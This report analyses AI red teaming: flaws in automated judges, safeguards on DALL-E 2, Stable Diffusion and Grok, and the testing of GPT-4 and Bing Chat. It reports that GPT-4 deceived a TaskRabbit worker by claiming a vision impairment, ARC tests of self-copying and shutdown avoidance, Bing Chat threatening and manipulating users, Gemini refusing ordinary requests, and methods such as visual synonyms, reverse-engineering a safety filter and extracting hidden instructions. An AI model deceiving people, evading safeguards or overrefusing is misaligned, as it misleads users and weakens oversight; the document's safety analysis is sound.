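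An attack's measured success also depends on how many tries it gets. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison in which a new attack succeeded 89% of the time and an established one 31%. The new attack had 392 chances at each request and needed only one success, while the older one had a single chance. In their own experiment, they gave Meta's Llama 2 model 160 supposedly harmful requests from another study, unaltered, 50 times each, with its randomness turned up. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in the original study had scored 88% with a slightly different judge, so it may have worked little better than repeating the unaltered request.

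Some of the 160 requests weren't harmful either. One asked how the subscription model of adult websites works. Ten requests were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, but Chouldechova and colleagues thought only one clearly did.

### How wrong judges are in practice

Recent checks of automated judges against human readers have found problems comparable to wrongly flagging 5% of harmless outputs. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave the same 1,040 outputs to eight automated judges. The outputs came from two Llama models attacked with a method that uses gradients to compute a string of characters to add to a request. A human reader counted 4.2% of the attacks on one model and 5.0% of those on the other as successful. The judges' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

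Two automated judges gave opposite results for which model was more vulnerable. The classifier from *HarmBench* gave attack success rates of 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, largely because it missed fake news and fake reviews written by Llama 3. OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%. It flagged 34 Llama 3 outputs that the human reader considered harmless. Nearly all of these were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs and other weapons, and were apparently counted as successful attacks because of their subject. After the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, only the moderation tool's gap between the models remained statistically significant.

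Judges also need a threshold for success. One of the eight judges scored outputs from 1 to 5, and the success rate was 4.6% if a score of 3 counted but 1.3% if only a 5 did. Published papers often don't explain such choices. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that 66 reported attack success rates. Twenty-three gave no definition of harm, and only five developed their own.

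The human labels in this study came from one person, and the models were old by 2026. But all eight judges rated a second attack, which alters the model's internals so that it stops refusing, as far stronger than the first, although their estimates of the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points. It seems reasonable to trust a gap that large and to be suspicious of a gap of three or four points.

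*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports worse results. Its researchers ran automated attacks on four models and had people rate 6,642 outputs that one automated judge had flagged as harmful. People agreed that 1,437 of them were harmful, or about 22%, which is close to the 16% in the worked example. (The paper appears to swap the percentages for harmful and harmless.) Four other automated judges did only slightly better than guessing at separating real failures from false alarms in a balanced selection of these outputs.

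The title of *A Coin Flip for Safety* makes judges sound worse than they are. Its test included only outputs that one judge had already flagged, which removed most of the easy cases, such as plain refusals. In Wan and colleagues' study, all eight judges passed the same 918 of the 1,040 outputs. Judges handle most outputs well but do badly on the doubtful remainder, which contains most of the real failures. This also helps explain why the *HarmBench* classifier agreed with people 93% of the time on its own validation set but was only 45% accurate on some of the outputs in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. None of that paper's four judges was a leading general-purpose model, and a stronger model might do better.

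### Harder to define, solve and evaluate?

Mazeika and colleagues compare the older research on adversarial examples with automated red teaming:

| Adversarial examples | Automated red teaming |
|---|---|
| Attacker alters an existing input | Attacker writes a test from scratch |
| The input must keep its meaning | Any input is allowed |
| A limit on the size of the change | No limit |
| Defensive training makes the model less sensitive to small changes | Defensive training restricts what the model may produce |
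| Mostly classifiers | Mostly generative models |

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that attacks on language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than attacks on classifiers, and that another decade of research may therefore produce little real progress. Nicholas Carlini, a co-author, also led the 2019 guide to testing classifiers.

They say the problem is harder to define because "harmful" has no formal meaning and attackers can write whatever they like. It isn't clear what should count as an attack. For example, if a user asks a model to repeat a harmful sentence and the model does so, this reveals no new weakness.

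Language models are harder to defend than image classifiers because good attacks on them are hard to compute. A program can make a pixel slightly brighter and measure the effect, but it can't change a word by a similarly small amount. Automated attacks on classifiers outperformed people and reliably found the worst cases, but Rando and colleagues report that people still find worse failures in language models than programs do. Developers therefore can't automatically generate the strongest attacks and train their models to resist them.

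Evaluation is harder partly because a defense may filter outputs with a model similar to the judge. It can then get a nearly perfect score while letting through everything that both models miss. A model that refuses every request also looks perfectly safe. Companies change their models without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a result.

Some failures can be identified without a judge's opinion. In 2022, Perez and colleagues were already using a program to check whether an answer copied 13 words from the training data. Mazeika and colleagues use a similar check for copyrighted books and lyrics, comparing short stretches of the output with the original. When an agent, a model that acts through tools, reads a prompt injection with an instruction to send an email, the tester can check whether it sent the email. Rando and colleagues accept this last example, and would like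 researchers to concentrate on precisely defined problems of this kind when the aim is scientific understanding.

This resolves much of the complaint about evaluation, at least for theft of data, copying and unauthorized actions, but it doesn't help testers find attacks. If an agent resists 1,000 prompt injections, the tester knows for certain that none of them worked, but a cleverer one still might. Robust accuracy always had the same weakness, but testers of classifiers had stronger automated attacks, so their failure to break a model was better evidence that it was robust.

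An exact check may also measure something slightly different from the harm. Of the 32 Social Security numbers that Perez and colleagues matched to the training data, 31 were apparently fake, including obvious sequences of digits. Every match was correct, but somebody still had to decide which ones mattered. No exact check exists for insults, biased stories or a bad reply to someone in distress. A red team that relied only on exact checks would miss many of the harms that became important once the public could use these systems.

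Rando and colleagues discuss another reply, that the old problem was clear because it was artificial. This reply has considerable merit, since researchers gave up a precise measure of something real attackers seldom seemed to do for a rough measure of something that happens all the time. Rando and colleagues grant that showing a model can produce harmful content is worthwhile even if nobody can quantify the harm, but they object when researchers treat such demonstrations as measurements of progress.

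### What automated attacks find and miss

Automated red teaming has expanded far beyond using one model to generate half a million questions for another. *HarmBench* alone covers 510 forbidden behaviors, 18 attack methods and 33 models. Mazeika and colleagues found that every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, but no attack worked well against all of them. A developer who tests with a single method can therefore happen to pick one that the model resists and miss its other weaknesses. The researchers also trained a model to resist one algorithmically generated attack, which then succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with about 30% against the next most resistant models. The training helped less against attacks that worked differently.

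In *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) describe a system that writes new tests automatically and reveals substantially more unsafe behavior than fixed sets of questions. They also report that a Chinese-language test revealed weaknesses that English ones had missed. Their review, from the technology company Infosys, is broad and examines few of these results critically, but both findings fit the earlier experiments. Ganguli and colleagues had seen a model pass a fixed test and then do no better against people.

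More attempts don't always produce more harmful outputs, though. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people saw no consistent increase in harmfulness as the attacks refined their prompts. One attack tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request and keeps the output that a judge rates most harmful. With that many attempts, the judge is likely to mistake at least one harmless output for a harmful one. If the judge wrongly flagged 5% of harmless outputs, and its errors were independent, even 50 harmless outputs would produce at least one false alarm 92% of the time. In one comparison, this attack had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterward.

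Adding more judges didn't solve the problem, because they often made the same mistakes. The researchers got better results by collecting several flagged outputs for each behavior instead of stopping at the first. They also raised the judges' average accuracy to 70% by keeping only the 41 behaviors that judges handled best, but this left out the harms that are hardest to recognize.

In 2022, Perez and colleagues had suggested the simpler precaution of having people or other classifiers check the outputs that a flawed classifier flagged. In the worked example, a person would read 59 outputs instead of 1,000 and find nine or ten real failures, which is enough to show developers what needs fixing. To estimate how often the model fails, someone would also have to read a sample of the 941 outputs that the classifier passed.

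## Image generators: DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion and Grok

Pictures can be even harder to judge than text, because the harm may depend on facts outside the picture, such as whether the person in it is real and agreed to appear. Companies have released image generators in very different ways. In April 2022 OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 to a few hundred people. That August a smaller company, Stability AI, let anyone download Stable Diffusion. Users of the social network X could edit photographs with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and around the start of 2026 many used it to make people in photographs appear undressed.

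### DALL-E 2's outside testers

In February 2022, two months before the release, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to find as many flaws in DALL-E 2 as they could. Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) reports that one of their main suggestions was to let in only trusted users at first. OpenAI agreed and gave access to a group of about 400 employees, board members, and selected academics and artists, who could use the system only for non-commercial purposes. By contrast, OpenAI had let selected companies use its earlier text generator, GPT-3, commercially while scholars were still studying its biases.

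OpenAI described DALL-E 2's risks in a system card, a developer's published account of how it tested a model and what it found. In the card's examples of bias, DALL-E 2 drew only men when asked for "a builder" and only women when asked for "a flight attendant", NBC News' *No quick fix* reported.

The testers also got sexual images past the safeguards by describing harmless things that look like forbidden ones. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) call these descriptions "visual synonyms" in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*. OpenAI strengthened its defenses against this technique before the release.

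A user can also run into the same kind of failure by accident. OpenAI called this "spurious content" and gave the example of a request for toys that produces pictures of real guns. Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Nibbler* that the company admitted it had only partly covered this problem and needed far more red teaming. They organized a public contest to fill the gap.

OpenAI had also tried to keep the model from learning to draw violent and sexual images by removing them from the hundreds of millions of captioned pictures it used for training, according to its *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*. The filter reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects*. As a result, the model drew fewer women, although the filter was partly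 meant to protect them. OpenAI largely corrected this by giving the rarer remaining images more weight in training, which brought both changes down to about 1%.

OpenAI then widened access in steps. On May 18, its *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) reported that users had made more than 3 million images in about six weeks and that the company had improved its text filters as a result. To match that total, the 23 outside testers would have had to make more than 130,000 images each. OpenAI now began to admit up to 1,000 new people a week. In July it started inviting a million people from its waiting list, and in September it dropped the list.

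Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, told Vox that many aspects of real use were unpredictable and that it was valuable "to get in contact with reality". He also said that some of the company's researchers wanted to release the system because competitors were catching up. Both reasons were probably real, and a gradual release let OpenAI learn from actual use while responding to competitors.

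### Correcting bias, and overcorrecting it

In July 2022 OpenAI changed how DALL-E 2 handled prompts that mentioned a person without giving race or gender, such as "firefighter". OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* says that after the change, users in an internal evaluation were 12 times as likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. That means at most about 8% said so before, since 12 times any larger share would exceed 100%. OpenAI applied the change to the whole system without retraining the model. Outside researchers noticed that DALL-E 2 seemed to be quietly adding words such as "black" and "female" to prompts, according to a report listed by the AI Incident Database.

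A correction of this kind works for a prompt about firefighters, who can be anyone, but fails when the prompt implies what the people should look like without stating it. In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini found that it drew Nazi-era German soldiers and American founding fathers as people of color. Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people within weeks of launching the feature. Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive responsible, said Google had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to account for cases where a range was clearly wrong. He said the model had also become too cautious and refused some ordinary requests.

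A tester who asked Gemini for 50 pictures of a doctor and counted the men and women, much as Microsoft's team did with its secretary and boss, would have found nothing wrong. To catch an overcorrection, testers also need prompts for which variety is a mistake, and a team worried about too little diversity may not think of them.

### What changes when anyone can download the model

DALL-E 2's system card warned that even a harmless preview could lead others to invest more in similar technology. Four months later, Stability AI released a comparable model, Stable Diffusion. The company announced a limited release for researchers on August 10, 2022, and released the model to everyone 12 days later. The release included the model's weights, or parameters, so anyone with a good enough computer can run the model without contacting the developer again.

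| | DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Time from limited release to open access | Nearly six months | 12 days |
| Can the developer see what people make? | Yes | Not on their own computers |
| Can it fix the model for everyone? | Yes | No, old copies stay as they are |
| Can it withdraw the model? | Yes | No |
| Can outsiders take the safeguards apart? | No | Yes |

DALL-E 2 does better in the first four rows. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* page lists filters on prompts and uploaded pictures, along with automated and human monitoring. Ahmad and colleagues point out that only tests of a released system cover all its safeguards, including how it detects and responds to misuse. A downloaded model has no such safeguards to test. The developer can publish a better version, but people who want the old one for harmful uses will still have it.

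The last row, though, shows an advantage of open models. Outsiders can test an open model as often and as thoroughly as they like, and nobody can change it during the tests, as a company can with a model it hosts.

Pre-release testing also becomes more important when the weights are public, because it is the last chance to change every copy. Stable Diffusion had very little. Its safety filter was not in the version for researchers, and its developers added it only three days before the public release, as Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, discovered from the public record of changes to the code. (Javier Rando later led the paper arguing that attacks on language models are harder to study than attacks on classifiers.)

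### What Stable Diffusion's filter covered

The filter looked at finished pictures. It used CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers, called vectors, so that a picture and a caption describing it point in similar directions. For two vectors a and b, the usual measure of this is cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|),

where |a| is the length of a. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The filter compared each picture with 17 stored vectors that stood for forbidden concepts. If the similarity to any of them exceeded that concept's threshold, the user got a black square.

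Three more vectors stood for concepts that needed special care. If a picture came close to one of these, the filter lowered the thresholds for the other 17. For example, if a threshold dropped from 0.20 to 0.18, the filter would block a picture that scored 0.19, which would normally pass.

The developers published the vectors but not the words behind them. Rando and colleagues recovered the words by running a long list of candidates through CLIP and looking for matches, much as one might recover a weak password from its scrambled form. They found 15 of the 17 exactly and came very close on the other two. All 17 concerned nudity or sex, and the three special concepts described children.

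The filter therefore didn't block violence or gore. It didn't stop violent pictures of children either, because lowering the thresholds for sexual concepts makes no difference to a picture that isn't sexual. Nothing limited realistic pictures of real people, which OpenAI tried to prevent in DALL-E 2. The filter was also unreliable at its main task, blocking sexual content. CLIP represents a picture as a whole, so sexual content could get through when it was only one part of a busy scene.

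The filter also sometimes blocked harmless images. When Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it blocked 8 of 15 harmless results. It blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, or an unnamed man or woman. CLIP apparently places pictures of Trump close to the forbidden concepts, which would have been hard to predict from the filter's design.

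When Rando and colleagues contacted them, the developers agreed that the filter was far from perfect and said they had hidden the words to spare users explicit material. That was a reasonable aim, but the secrecy meant that a company building an app on Stable Diffusion, perhaps one for children, had no documentation showing that the filter ignored violence. The words were in a public file all along, on a page of the nonprofit group LAION that the developers hadn't linked to.

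Rando and colleagues recommended that developers publish what their safeguards cover and where they fail, and name a contact for outsiders to report problems to. This would help app makers who want a working filter. It would do little to stop people who want harmful pictures, because the filter was a separate step after the model generated an image, and anyone running their own copy could leave it out.

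For that reason, Rando and colleagues thought that removing sensitive pictures from the training data was likely to work much better than any filter on the output. Removing them had side effects when OpenAI tried it. It also isn't permanent in an open model, since someone with the weights can train the model further on the kinds of pictures the developer removed.

### Harmless words, harmful pictures

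Image generators can produce unsafe pictures from prompts that look safe, whereas a request that leads a language model to a dangerous answer often looks dangerous itself. For example, a prompt for red liquid on the ground can produce a picture that looks like blood without mentioning blood. Quaye and colleagues ran a contest, Adversarial Nibbler, in which they asked the public to find prompts like this.

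The first round ran from July 1 to October 10, 2023. Participants typed a prompt and got up to 12 pictures from DALL-E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, in random order and without the models' names. They could submit any harmful picture and say what was wrong with it, how they had produced it and which group of people it affected. Five of 14 professional raters checked each submission. A participant earned 0.2 points for every rater who called the prompt safe and the picture unsafe, and extra credit for variety.

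The public testing reached a fairly narrow group of people. In all, 214 people tried at least one prompt, and 88 of them submitted 1,518 pairs of prompts and pictures. One enthusiast tried about 7,161 prompts and supplied about 37% of the submissions, so Quaye and colleagues included only a sample of that person's work in their analysis. Judging by website visits, more than half of the participants were in North America and almost none were in Africa.

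Participants and raters agreed on some kinds of harm much more than on others:

| Type of failure | Reported by participants | Seen by at least 1 of 5 raters | Seen by at least 3 of 5 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 821 | 828 | 769 |
| Violent or graphic | 322 | 386 | 214 |
| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 150 | 3 |
| Hate symbols and harassment | 36 | 119 | 4 |

Participants reported 407 cases of stereotyping (third row), but a majority of raters confirmed only three. Quaye and colleagues suggest that people's backgrounds strongly influence what they see as a stereotype, and the raters were probably a less diverse group than the participants. Another likely reason is that raters saw one picture at a time, while bias often shows only across many, as in Microsoft's test. A participant who had tried the prompt several times, and seen up to 12 pictures each time, might have noticed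 a pattern that the raters couldn't see.

Raters also disagreed with participants about the prompts. The contest aimed to collect safe prompts that produced unsafe pictures, but by the raters' majority vote, only about 31% of the submissions fit that description. In about 48%, the raters did not consider the prompt safe, and in the other 21%, both the prompt and the picture seemed harmless to them. Quaye and colleagues think the raters recognized the intention behind some innocent-looking wording.

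Automated safety classifiers were much worse at this. The researchers ran the submissions through five classifiers for text and seven for pictures. The text classifiers missed 69% of the prompts that people did not consider safe, and the image classifiers missed 14% of the pictures that people did not consider safe. These were hard cases, because participants had picked prompts that got past the generators' own safeguards, so neither figure is a normal error rate. But the difference suggests that a company that checks only prompts will miss a lot that it could catch by checking the pictures.

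OpenAI has since added checks on both prompts and finished images. Its *DALL·E 3 System Card*, from October 2023, lists refusals by ChatGPT and classifiers that examine the prompt, among other measures. In 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* described a system that can refuse a request before it reaches the image model and then uses a second model to examine the text, any uploaded pictures and the finished image.

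The contest was useful for the variety of failures it turned up. It couldn't measure how often the generators failed, because participants looked for failures and submitted only those. Some prompts worked because the models ignored words such as "not". Others relied on religious rules or slang that the models didn't account for and their developers presumably didn't know about. Participants reported using no particular method of attack in half of the submissions, so ordinary users could probably have had the same results by accident.

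### Grok and photographs of real people

Three years before the Grok episode, OpenAI was blocking realistic pictures of real people's faces, and Rando and colleagues had pointed out that Stable Diffusion did not block them. The risk was well known, but Grok made misuse easier because users could start from an existing photograph of someone and share the result on the same social network.

Starting in late December 2025, X users used Grok's account on the site to edit photographs of real people, mostly women and in some cases children, to show them in very little clothing. The French organization AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from December 25 to January 1. According to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*, AI Forensics found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images. Of these people, 81% appeared to be women and 2% appeared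 to be 18 or younger. About 6% of the images showed public figures. AI Forensics counted more than 350 such figures, about a third of them politicians.

Google's Gemini model estimated the ages, so the 2% figure is uncertain. If Gemini wrongly put even 1% of adults in the younger group, about half of that group would be mistakes. The group also includes 18-year-olds, who are adults. But Gemini may also have mistaken some teenagers for adults, so the true share could be higher.

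The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, made a larger estimate. From a sample of 20,000 images, it calculated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, or roughly 190 a minute, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children. The estimate for children is based on only about 100 pictures in the sample, so it could easily be off by a fifth. Neither organization could tell from a picture whether the person shown had consented. Not every picture in these counts was illegal, but even if most were lawful, the number of victims would still be very large.

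X first limited the Grok account's image tools to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of users but did not fix the problem. In mid-January it said it had blocked edits of real people into revealing clothing. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, called this a "welcome development" on January 15 but continued the investigation it had opened three days earlier, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*. The UK's privacy regulator also began an investigation. The European Commission had already ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, as The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes* reported. The Commission opened a formal investigation later in January.

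Ofcom is asking whether X updated its risk assessment before making any significant change to its service, a step close to red teaming. The Online Safety Act requires platforms to do this, and Mann (2026), in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*, lists it among the duties that X may have neglected. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, a court can also order internet providers to block a site.

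The Act fits image generators badly because Parliament wrote it mainly for services where people share things with each other. Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* explains that the Act treats a harmful AI picture posted on a social network like any other post. But it doesn't cover a chatbot that interacts only with its user, doesn't search several websites or databases and can't produce pornography. On February 3 Ofcom concluded that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. Ofcom continued to investigate X over what people could see on its social network.

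Ofcom then did its own post-release testing in February and March, when its researchers audited Grok on X using accounts and devices that the regulator controlled. The audit gave Ofcom evidence that didn't depend on X's answers to its questions, and let it check whether the January changes worked for ordinary users.

The investigation was still open when Ofcom last reported on it, on October 14, 2026. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says that the regulator had found a weakness in how X kept children from accessing pornography, which was not directly related to the reports about Grok. X fixed it immediately. Ofcom then stopped looking at the duties to protect children from harmful material, without making any findings on them, and concentrated on illegal content. If Ofcom believes that X broke the law, it must issue a provisional decision and let the company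 respond before it can impose a fine. Nine months after opening the case, it had not issued a provisional decision, and it promised another update before the end of the year.

Ofcom (2026) then widened its attention to other technology firms, warning them on September 9 that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes, which are realistic fake pictures or recordings of real people. OpenAI acknowledges in *ChatGPT Images 2.5* that the new model is more realistic than its predecessor and, without safeguards, could produce more believable sexual and political deepfakes.

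A developer can test for most of this before release. Adult volunteers can supply photographs of themselves and agree to what the testers will try, and the testers can see whether the system refuses. These tests don't take much expertise, and a few days of them would very probably have revealed what Grok would do.

### When the test itself is a crime

Using volunteers cannot make it lawful to test an image generator for sexual images of children. In the United Kingdom, creating such an image is a crime even if it shows no real child, as long as it looks like a photograph. Red teamers usually ask a model for prohibited content and see whether it produces it. In this case, a tester who finds a failure has also committed an offense, and weaker safeguards make that more likely.

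Developers have therefore had to test indirectly. They can run written requests through a prompt filter that isn't connected to the image model and count how many it stops. They can also test whether a model will make sexual images of adults, and avoid training it on both sexual material and pictures of children. But generators are good at combining things that never appeared together in their training data, such as an astronaut and a horse, so clean data doesn't guarantee a safe model. Testing the parts separately also can't establish with certainty what the whole system would produce.

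In November 2025, a few weeks before the Grok episode, the British government proposed a legal exception in an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. Ministers could authorize AI developers and child-protection organizations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce such images. The foundation's analysts already examine reports of child abuse material and help get it removed, so they have experience handling it securely and supporting staff who have to look at it. The government said the change would also let authorized testers check safeguards against extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

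The exception allows testing but doesn't require any company to test its models. It would be most useful for models that anyone can download, if the testing happened before release. After release, an authorized tester could still show that a model produces illegal images, but the developer couldn't change the copies people had already downloaded.

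## Expert testing meets the public: GPT-4 and Bing Chat, 2022 to 2023

Outside experts had been testing OpenAI's GPT-4 in private for months when Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot based on the model, to the public. They had concentrated on weapons, cyberattacks and propaganda. Within days of the release, users were posting replies in which the chatbot insulted them, argued with them or claimed to love them.

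| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2022 | OpenAI begins to recruit outside experts to test GPT-4 |
| November 30, 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, which runs on an older model |
| February 7, 2023 | Microsoft opens Bing Chat to a limited group of users |
| February 17, 2023 | Microsoft limits the length of conversations |
| March 10, 2023 | OpenAI's staff carry out adversarial tests on the final version of GPT-4 |
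| March 14, 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 with a system card, and Microsoft confirms that Bing has been using the model |

Bing's users had therefore been talking to a version of GPT-4 for five weeks before OpenAI published its account of the risks.

### What the experts tested

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains that account. OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts, over twice as many as the 23 who had tested DALL-E 2, and thanks 41 of them by name. They came from fairness, alignment research, trust and safety, disinformation, chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, economics, human-computer interaction, law, education and healthcare. A chemist or a nuclear specialist is much better placed to tell a dangerous answer from a useless one than Anthropic's crowdworkers were.

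The experts tested early versions of GPT-4, including one with very few safeguards, and later versions whose safeguards were still in development. All of these versions preceded the one OpenAI released.

The expert testers wanted to know what GPT-4 would make easier for a malicious person. For weapons research, they put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines and compared how long it took.

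| Subject | What GPT-4 could do | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | Shorten research, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy | Answers were often vague, impractical or wrong, and testers couldn't get it to design new biochemical substances |
| Computer security | Explain some flaws in code and draft realistic phishing emails | It was poor at turning flaws into working attacks |
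| Propaganda | Rival human propagandists in many areas, especially with a human editor | It made things up, which matters where propaganda has to be reliable |

One tester connected GPT-4 to tools for searching the chemical literature and placing orders. Starting from a harmless leukemia drug, GPT-4 used the tools to find similar chemicals that were for sale. When the tester ordered one, the supplier asked for a university or laboratory address but delivered it to the tester's home. OpenAI couldn't say whether the supplier made a mistake or knew that the tester worked at a university.

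The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit group, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers, acquire money and avoid being shut down, and found it ineffective at all three. During one task, GPT-4 got a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs site, to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out of websites. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 answered that it had a vision impairment. ARC couldn't train the model further for these tasks and never had the final version, which was better at some of the relevant skills. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgment would require both the further training and the final version.

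### What OpenAI changed, and what it admitted

OpenAI filtered sexual text out of the training data, then used human ratings to train GPT-4 to refuse harmful requests. It also used GPT-4 to sort the model's own answers into written categories, such as proper refusals, evasive refusals, forbidden content and safe replies. Training then rewarded GPT-4 for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Some of the requests came from the red team. This method can efficiently apply a written rule thousands of times, but it probably does little about failures that the model can't detect.

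According to OpenAI, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to requests for forbidden content. In a standard test it produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. Neither figure measures what the experts contributed, because the models differed in many other ways. The 82% is also relative, so it could describe a fall from 50% to 9% or from 5% to 0.9%.

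OpenAI said its red teaming of GPT-4 was not comprehensive. The experts mostly had university or industry backgrounds and ties to English-speaking Western countries, so the testing probably favored risks that academics and AI companies already worried about. The company had designed and tested its safeguards mainly in English. It also published an example of a jailbreak that still worked on the released model.

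The card lists twelve areas of risk. One includes harassing text that someone deliberately tries to produce, but none covers a chatbot that becomes hostile to its user.

### Bing Chat's first ten days

Bing Chat combined a version of GPT-4 with web search and a set of hidden instructions, which Microsoft placed before every conversation. By February 9, Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford, had gotten the chatbot to reveal the instructions, which included its internal name, Sydney, and a rule against disclosing that name. Microsoft confirmed that they were genuine. The leak itself did little harm, but it showed that a model could reveal information it had been instructed to keep secret.

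Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, also published the instructions. When he later asked Bing Chat for its opinion of him, it found his posts through its web search and called him a threat to its security. Another user asked when a film was showing. The chatbot insisted that it was still 2022 and, when he disagreed, told him he had not been a good user. On February 14, Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, talked to the chatbot for about two hours. It wrote that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

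Many other people reported worrying replies after long sessions, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft explains Bing Chat's bizarre behavior*. Its writer also received a reply that contradicted itself, crediting the quarterback Patrick Mahomes with both one and two Super Bowl wins.

Microsoft responded on February 15 with a review of the first week, *The new Bing & Edge*. It said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or give replies that were unhelpful or not in the tone Microsoft had designed. Microsoft said this happened because a very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Microsoft thought that the copying took a lot of prompting and that most people would never see it.

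The same review reported that 71% of the ratings on Bing's answers were positive. Such a figure is almost useless for detecting rare failures, because it would hardly change if one conversation in a thousand ended with the chatbot abusing the user.

Two days later Microsoft limited users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. It said the vast majority of people found what they wanted within 5 turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. It soon raised the limit to 6 turns per conversation. Microsoft wrote in a later update that it planned to raise the limit further and had added a turn counter and a choice between "precise", "balanced" and "creative" answers.

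The cap was crude because it also ended long conversations that were going well. But Microsoft could impose it immediately, without retraining the model, and it addressed both suspected causes by stopping sessions at a third of the length at which trouble had appeared.

### Reports from before the launch

Months earlier, in November 2022, a user of Microsoft's support forum had complained about much the same behavior, describing a rude chatbot called "Sidney" that dismissed the user's threat to report it. Microsoft told The Verge in February 2023 that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature, based on earlier models, that it had begun testing in India in late 2020.

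In June 2024 The New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the approval of a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. It then acknowledged that a small test had mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

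A member of the public had described the problem on Microsoft's own website more than two months before the launch, although the evidence here does not prove that the chatbot in that forum complaint was running on GPT-4. It is not known whether anyone responsible for the launch read the complaint. If they did, they underrated the problem rather than failing to find it.

### Why the testing didn't prevent it

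OpenAI's experts weren't testing Bing Chat, so it is a little unfair to say they missed the problem. OpenAI's card covers two versions of GPT-4, neither of which was Microsoft's product. Microsoft did its own testing, and in an April 2023 account of its work on the new Bing, it said it had used "state-of-the-art methods" before release to identify, measure and reduce possible harms.

Von Hagen's case shows how much the difference between model and product could matter. The chatbot called him a threat after it searched the web and found that he had published its instructions. A tester with GPT-4 alone, without the search engine or Microsoft's instructions, could not have reproduced that. When OpenAI recommended in its GPT-4 system card that powerful systems be tested in context, including for harmful feedback between people and systems, examples had been appearing in Bing for a month.

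Conversation length is the best-documented cause, since Microsoft named it and acted on it. It is reasonable to infer that testers mostly held short conversations, because nearly all the examples of harmful text printed in OpenAI's card are single exchanges, and OpenAI's automated tests scored the model's response to a prompt. Most attacks in Anthropic's experiment had also lasted one to four turns. Perez and colleagues had already reported in 2022 that offensive replies tended to become more common as an adversarial conversation went on.

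Suppose that 1% of conversations are long and 1% of the long ones turn hostile, or one conversation in 10,000 overall. Testers who hold 1,000 conversations with the usual mix of lengths have only about a 10% chance of seeing a hostile one (1 − 0.9999^1,000). If they hold only long conversations, 300 are enough for a 95% chance. Members of the public who hold a million ordinary conversations will see about 100 hostile ones.

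Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because von Hagen got his hostile answer almost at once. Microsoft also said that the model copied the user's tone, and this may be more important than the company suggested. OpenAI's experts had noticed something similar when they tested whether GPT-4 would write in favor of autocratic governments. They found it especially good at picking up subtle hints in the prompt and following the user's lead, which they reported as a finding about propaganda. The same tendency probably made the chatbot hostile to users who quarreled with it, but nobody has shown this directly.

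Another possible cause is that the public was more varied than the testers. Microsoft had users in 169 countries, while OpenAI's experts were mostly Western. But the best-known failures happened in English, to students and a journalist, so a more international team might not have found them. How people used the chat probably mattered more than where they lived. Microsoft wrote that people were using it for "social entertainment", which the company hadn't fully envisioned, so it had probably tested mostly searches.

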